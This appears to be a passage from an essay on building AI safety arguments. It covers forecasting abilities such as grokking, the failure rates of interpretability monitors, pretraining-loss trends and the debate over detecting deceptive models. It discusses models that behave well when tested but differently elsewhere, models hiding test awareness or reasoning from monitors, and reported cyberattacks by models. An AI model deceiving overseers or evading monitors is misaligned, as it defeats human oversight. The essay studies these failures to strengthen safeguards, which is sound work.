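This claim has the least support in the record. The timing law for induction heads may be accurate to within a factor of about two. That would be good enough for planning tests, because a developer could start testing frequently at half the predicted time. But researchers could fit the law only because they had watched dozens of models develop the same heads, and no such runs exist for an ability that no model has shown. Warning signals for grokking depend less on earlier runs, but they give little idea of when grokking will happen.

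Without a forecast, a developer can test more often, and past results can help them judge how often. In Olsson and colleagues' large models, the jump in in-context learning came 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. A developer who spaced 15 tests evenly would run the first after almost 7 per cent of training, when the change was already over. That test would detect the new ability, but too late for the developer to decide whether to let it develop.

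Tests on a smaller model may not help either. Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed, but Pan and colleagues' result suggests that reward hacking can depend on size. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether a new ability would depend on size.

A safety argument can also rely on prevention, which means removing something the ability needs. But blocking one mechanism prevents an ability only if no other mechanism can produce it. Şahin and colleagues' altered model formed hardly any strong induction heads. Someone who accepted the 2022 hypothesis about induction heads might have argued that the model could therefore learn little from its prompts, but they would have been wrong about few-shot learning.

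Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory supports a more modest claim, about conditions rather than timing. It implies that a network will keep its general ability under further training with weight decay if the training set stays large enough. A developer could use this to decide which changes to training need a new safety argument, but someone would first have to measure how large the training set must be for each task.

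### Would a monitor detect it?

Suppose a developer wants to know when a small network learns modular arithmetic, but has no test questions. This limitation is realistic, because nobody can write a test for a dangerous ability they haven't thought of. The developer knows the Fourier circuit, so they build a monitor that calculates excluded loss for each possible frequency and sounds an alarm if the highest value rises sharply. The monitor works well in trials on addition.

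The next network learns multiplication and groks. Its waves are regular only if we relabel the numbers by their exponents, so excluded loss should hardly rise at any frequency, and the monitor gives no alarm. Furuta and colleagues' frequency density, an existing measure, failed on multiplication in much the same way.

The developer could add a version of the monitor for multiplication, but only if they knew that multiplication was the task. Nobody has a complete list of the abilities a language model might acquire, or of the circuits that could produce each one. For example, a monitor that counted strong induction heads would probably have missed the few-shot learning in Şahin and colleagues' altered model. It could also keep counting heads after in-context learning had faded, as in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network.

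How reassuring the absence of an alarm should be depends on two error rates. The miss rate, m, is the share of cases with the ability in which there is no alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of cases without the ability in which there is an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the absence of an alarm changes the odds that the ability has formed as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

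The work on grokking and induction heads doesn't provide measured rates for a monitor like this one, so the following numbers are invented. The ability has a 10 per cent chance of forming before the next test. The monitor gives an alarm 95 per cent of the time when the known circuit forms, and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't, whether or not another circuit has formed.

| Share of cases with the ability that use the known circuit | Overall miss rate | Chance that the ability has formed, given no alarm |
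|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0% | 95% | 10% |

If the ability always comes from a different circuit, an alarm is equally likely whether or not the model has it, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence. The chance that the model has the ability stays at 10 per cent. If half the cases use the known circuit, the chance falls only to 5.5 per cent, even though the monitor performed very well in its trials.

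If the safety argument instead requires a chance of 0.1 per cent, the overall miss rate would have to be below about 0.86 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Even a monitor that never missed the known circuit could achieve this only if at least 99.1 per cent of cases used that circuit. Networks aren't that uniform even on modular addition, where Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular embeddings in only 34 per cent of their one-layer runs.

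Researchers would also need a lot of evidence to show that a monitor is this good. To be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 0.86 per cent, they would need about 350 runs in which the ability formed, with no misses. Xu's curvature alarm went off before 26 of 27 networks grokked, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 16 per cent. The runs would also have to resemble the one the developer wants to monitor, because tests on addition networks wouldn't show how often the monitor misses multiplication.

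False alarms are also a problem, because each one means stopping to investigate, and people may start to ignore alarms. If a run has 20 intervals between tests, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per interval gives an average of one false alarm per harmless run. To keep the chance of any false alarm in such a run below 10 per cent, the rate per interval would have to be about 0.5 per cent, assuming the intervals are independent. Changing the alarm threshold can usually reduce either false alarms or missed detections at the expense of the other, but no useful threshold will catch a circuit that leaves the measured quantity unchanged.

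### Does the present model work as described?

The descriptions of finished circuits are the most useful part of these accounts for a safety argument, at least for small networks, because researchers have tested them with ablations and, in a few cases, proofs.

The description a developer needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw from it. A developer who wants to conclude that a network will keep adding correctly hardly needs to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The algorithm matters a great deal for predicting what happens when one of the network's circles is damaged, because a Pizza network needs several circles to tell some sums apart. To conclude that the network does nothing except add, the developer has to account for all of it, including the 79 neurons that Nanda and colleagues' formulas describe less well.

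Safety arguments often need to show that some harmful behaviour is absent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) considers deception, where a model behaves well under testing but would act differently elsewhere. Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a circuit, but that it seems incredibly hard to prove no deception circuit exists, because they may have missed one. It is also unclear whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model.

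One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception circuit hidden in the rest. Something similar works for modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies of the logits and the network's loss improved. But another commenter said that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address. Another objection was that the simplified versions of a model that researchers can read may still carry information missing from their labels, so harmful behaviour could survive in the part researchers thought they understood.

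A wrong description may be worse than none if it makes a developer less careful. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The permutation networks show how this could happen. One description passed its ablations in every network tested, but other teams later offered different explanations of the same results.

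### Forecasts without explanations

A developer could avoid these problems by relying on trends instead of circuits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes something like this, with shared safety standards that use comparisons of models' loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. As Anthropic's chief science officer describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

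Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), with their colleague Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The first line shows the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The second, which starts in February 2026, shows it falling by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

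A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the earlier line would have been badly wrong by the end of the year. The line had fitted several years of data, but it did not show what kept the pace steady or what could change it. If a safety argument had assumed a year between two levels of loss, the actual gap might have been less than two months.

One early explanation, from the forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), attributes the break to a backlog of research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

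This explanation has the same weakness as the early accounts of grokking, because it came after the event it explains, but it does make a testable prediction. If a backlog caused the break, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the rapid fall could continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of improvements in training algorithms as early as 2027. Future models could provide evidence about which explanation is right, although both causes could be at work.

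It can be hard to identify what caused a break in a trend from the trend alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier break, when progress on three measures sped up as developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Within the same few months, developers also began using more computing power to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, so the timing can't show which change mattered most. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, possibly because it gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

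Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect abilities that models gain later. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could therefore encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

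Loss can also break from its trend without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two broader measures of capability stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss didn't. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra tokens they produce. A developer who relied on the loss alone might have expected a sharper jump in capability than those measures showed.

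### How much should safety depend on interpretability?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) makes the case for relying heavily on interpretability. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour while they don't know how their models work. He says observing behaviour isn't a reliable way to detect deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists isn't a reliable way to find terrorists. He wants something like a medical scan that would probably find a tendency to lie or seek power, and gave Anthropic's goal as reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027.

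In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei also said that researchers had found over 30 million features, or internal patterns that stand for concepts, in a medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, they had found at most about 3 per cent.

Nanda, who worked on both papers that expressed the early hope, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because AI systems might make research breakthroughs that people wouldn't. He also argues that critics of behavioural tests are right about the tests' flaws but often fail to hold interpretability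 to the same standard.

The disagreement is partly about how reliable a safeguard has to be. Nanda suggests roughly defining high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. A scan that found 90 per cent of problems would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems but fall far short of Nanda's standard.

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using as one layer of defence, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose the invented monitor misses half the cases in which the ability has formed, because they don't use the known circuit. The developer adds a behavioural test that misses 10 per cent of these cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the two make their mistakes independently and neither gives an alarm, the chance that the ability has formed falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent using the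 behavioural test alone. The monitor gives no extra benefit if it misses every case that the behavioural test misses.

In 2025, Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to catch problems than interpretability. That method has since become less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Looking inside models is therefore more important, but that doesn't improve the accuracy of the tools for doing it.

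Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully explaining how models work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

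Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model describes the model's internal activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

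Unlike the monitor for modular arithmetic, this tool doesn't require anyone to specify a circuit in advance, so it could reveal something researchers weren't looking for. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and a plausible description could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The agents did better with the tool than with the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Developers could use tests like this to estimate a miss rate, because they know which problems were planted. The estimate may be too optimistic, though, if planted problems are easier to detect than those that develop during ordinary training.
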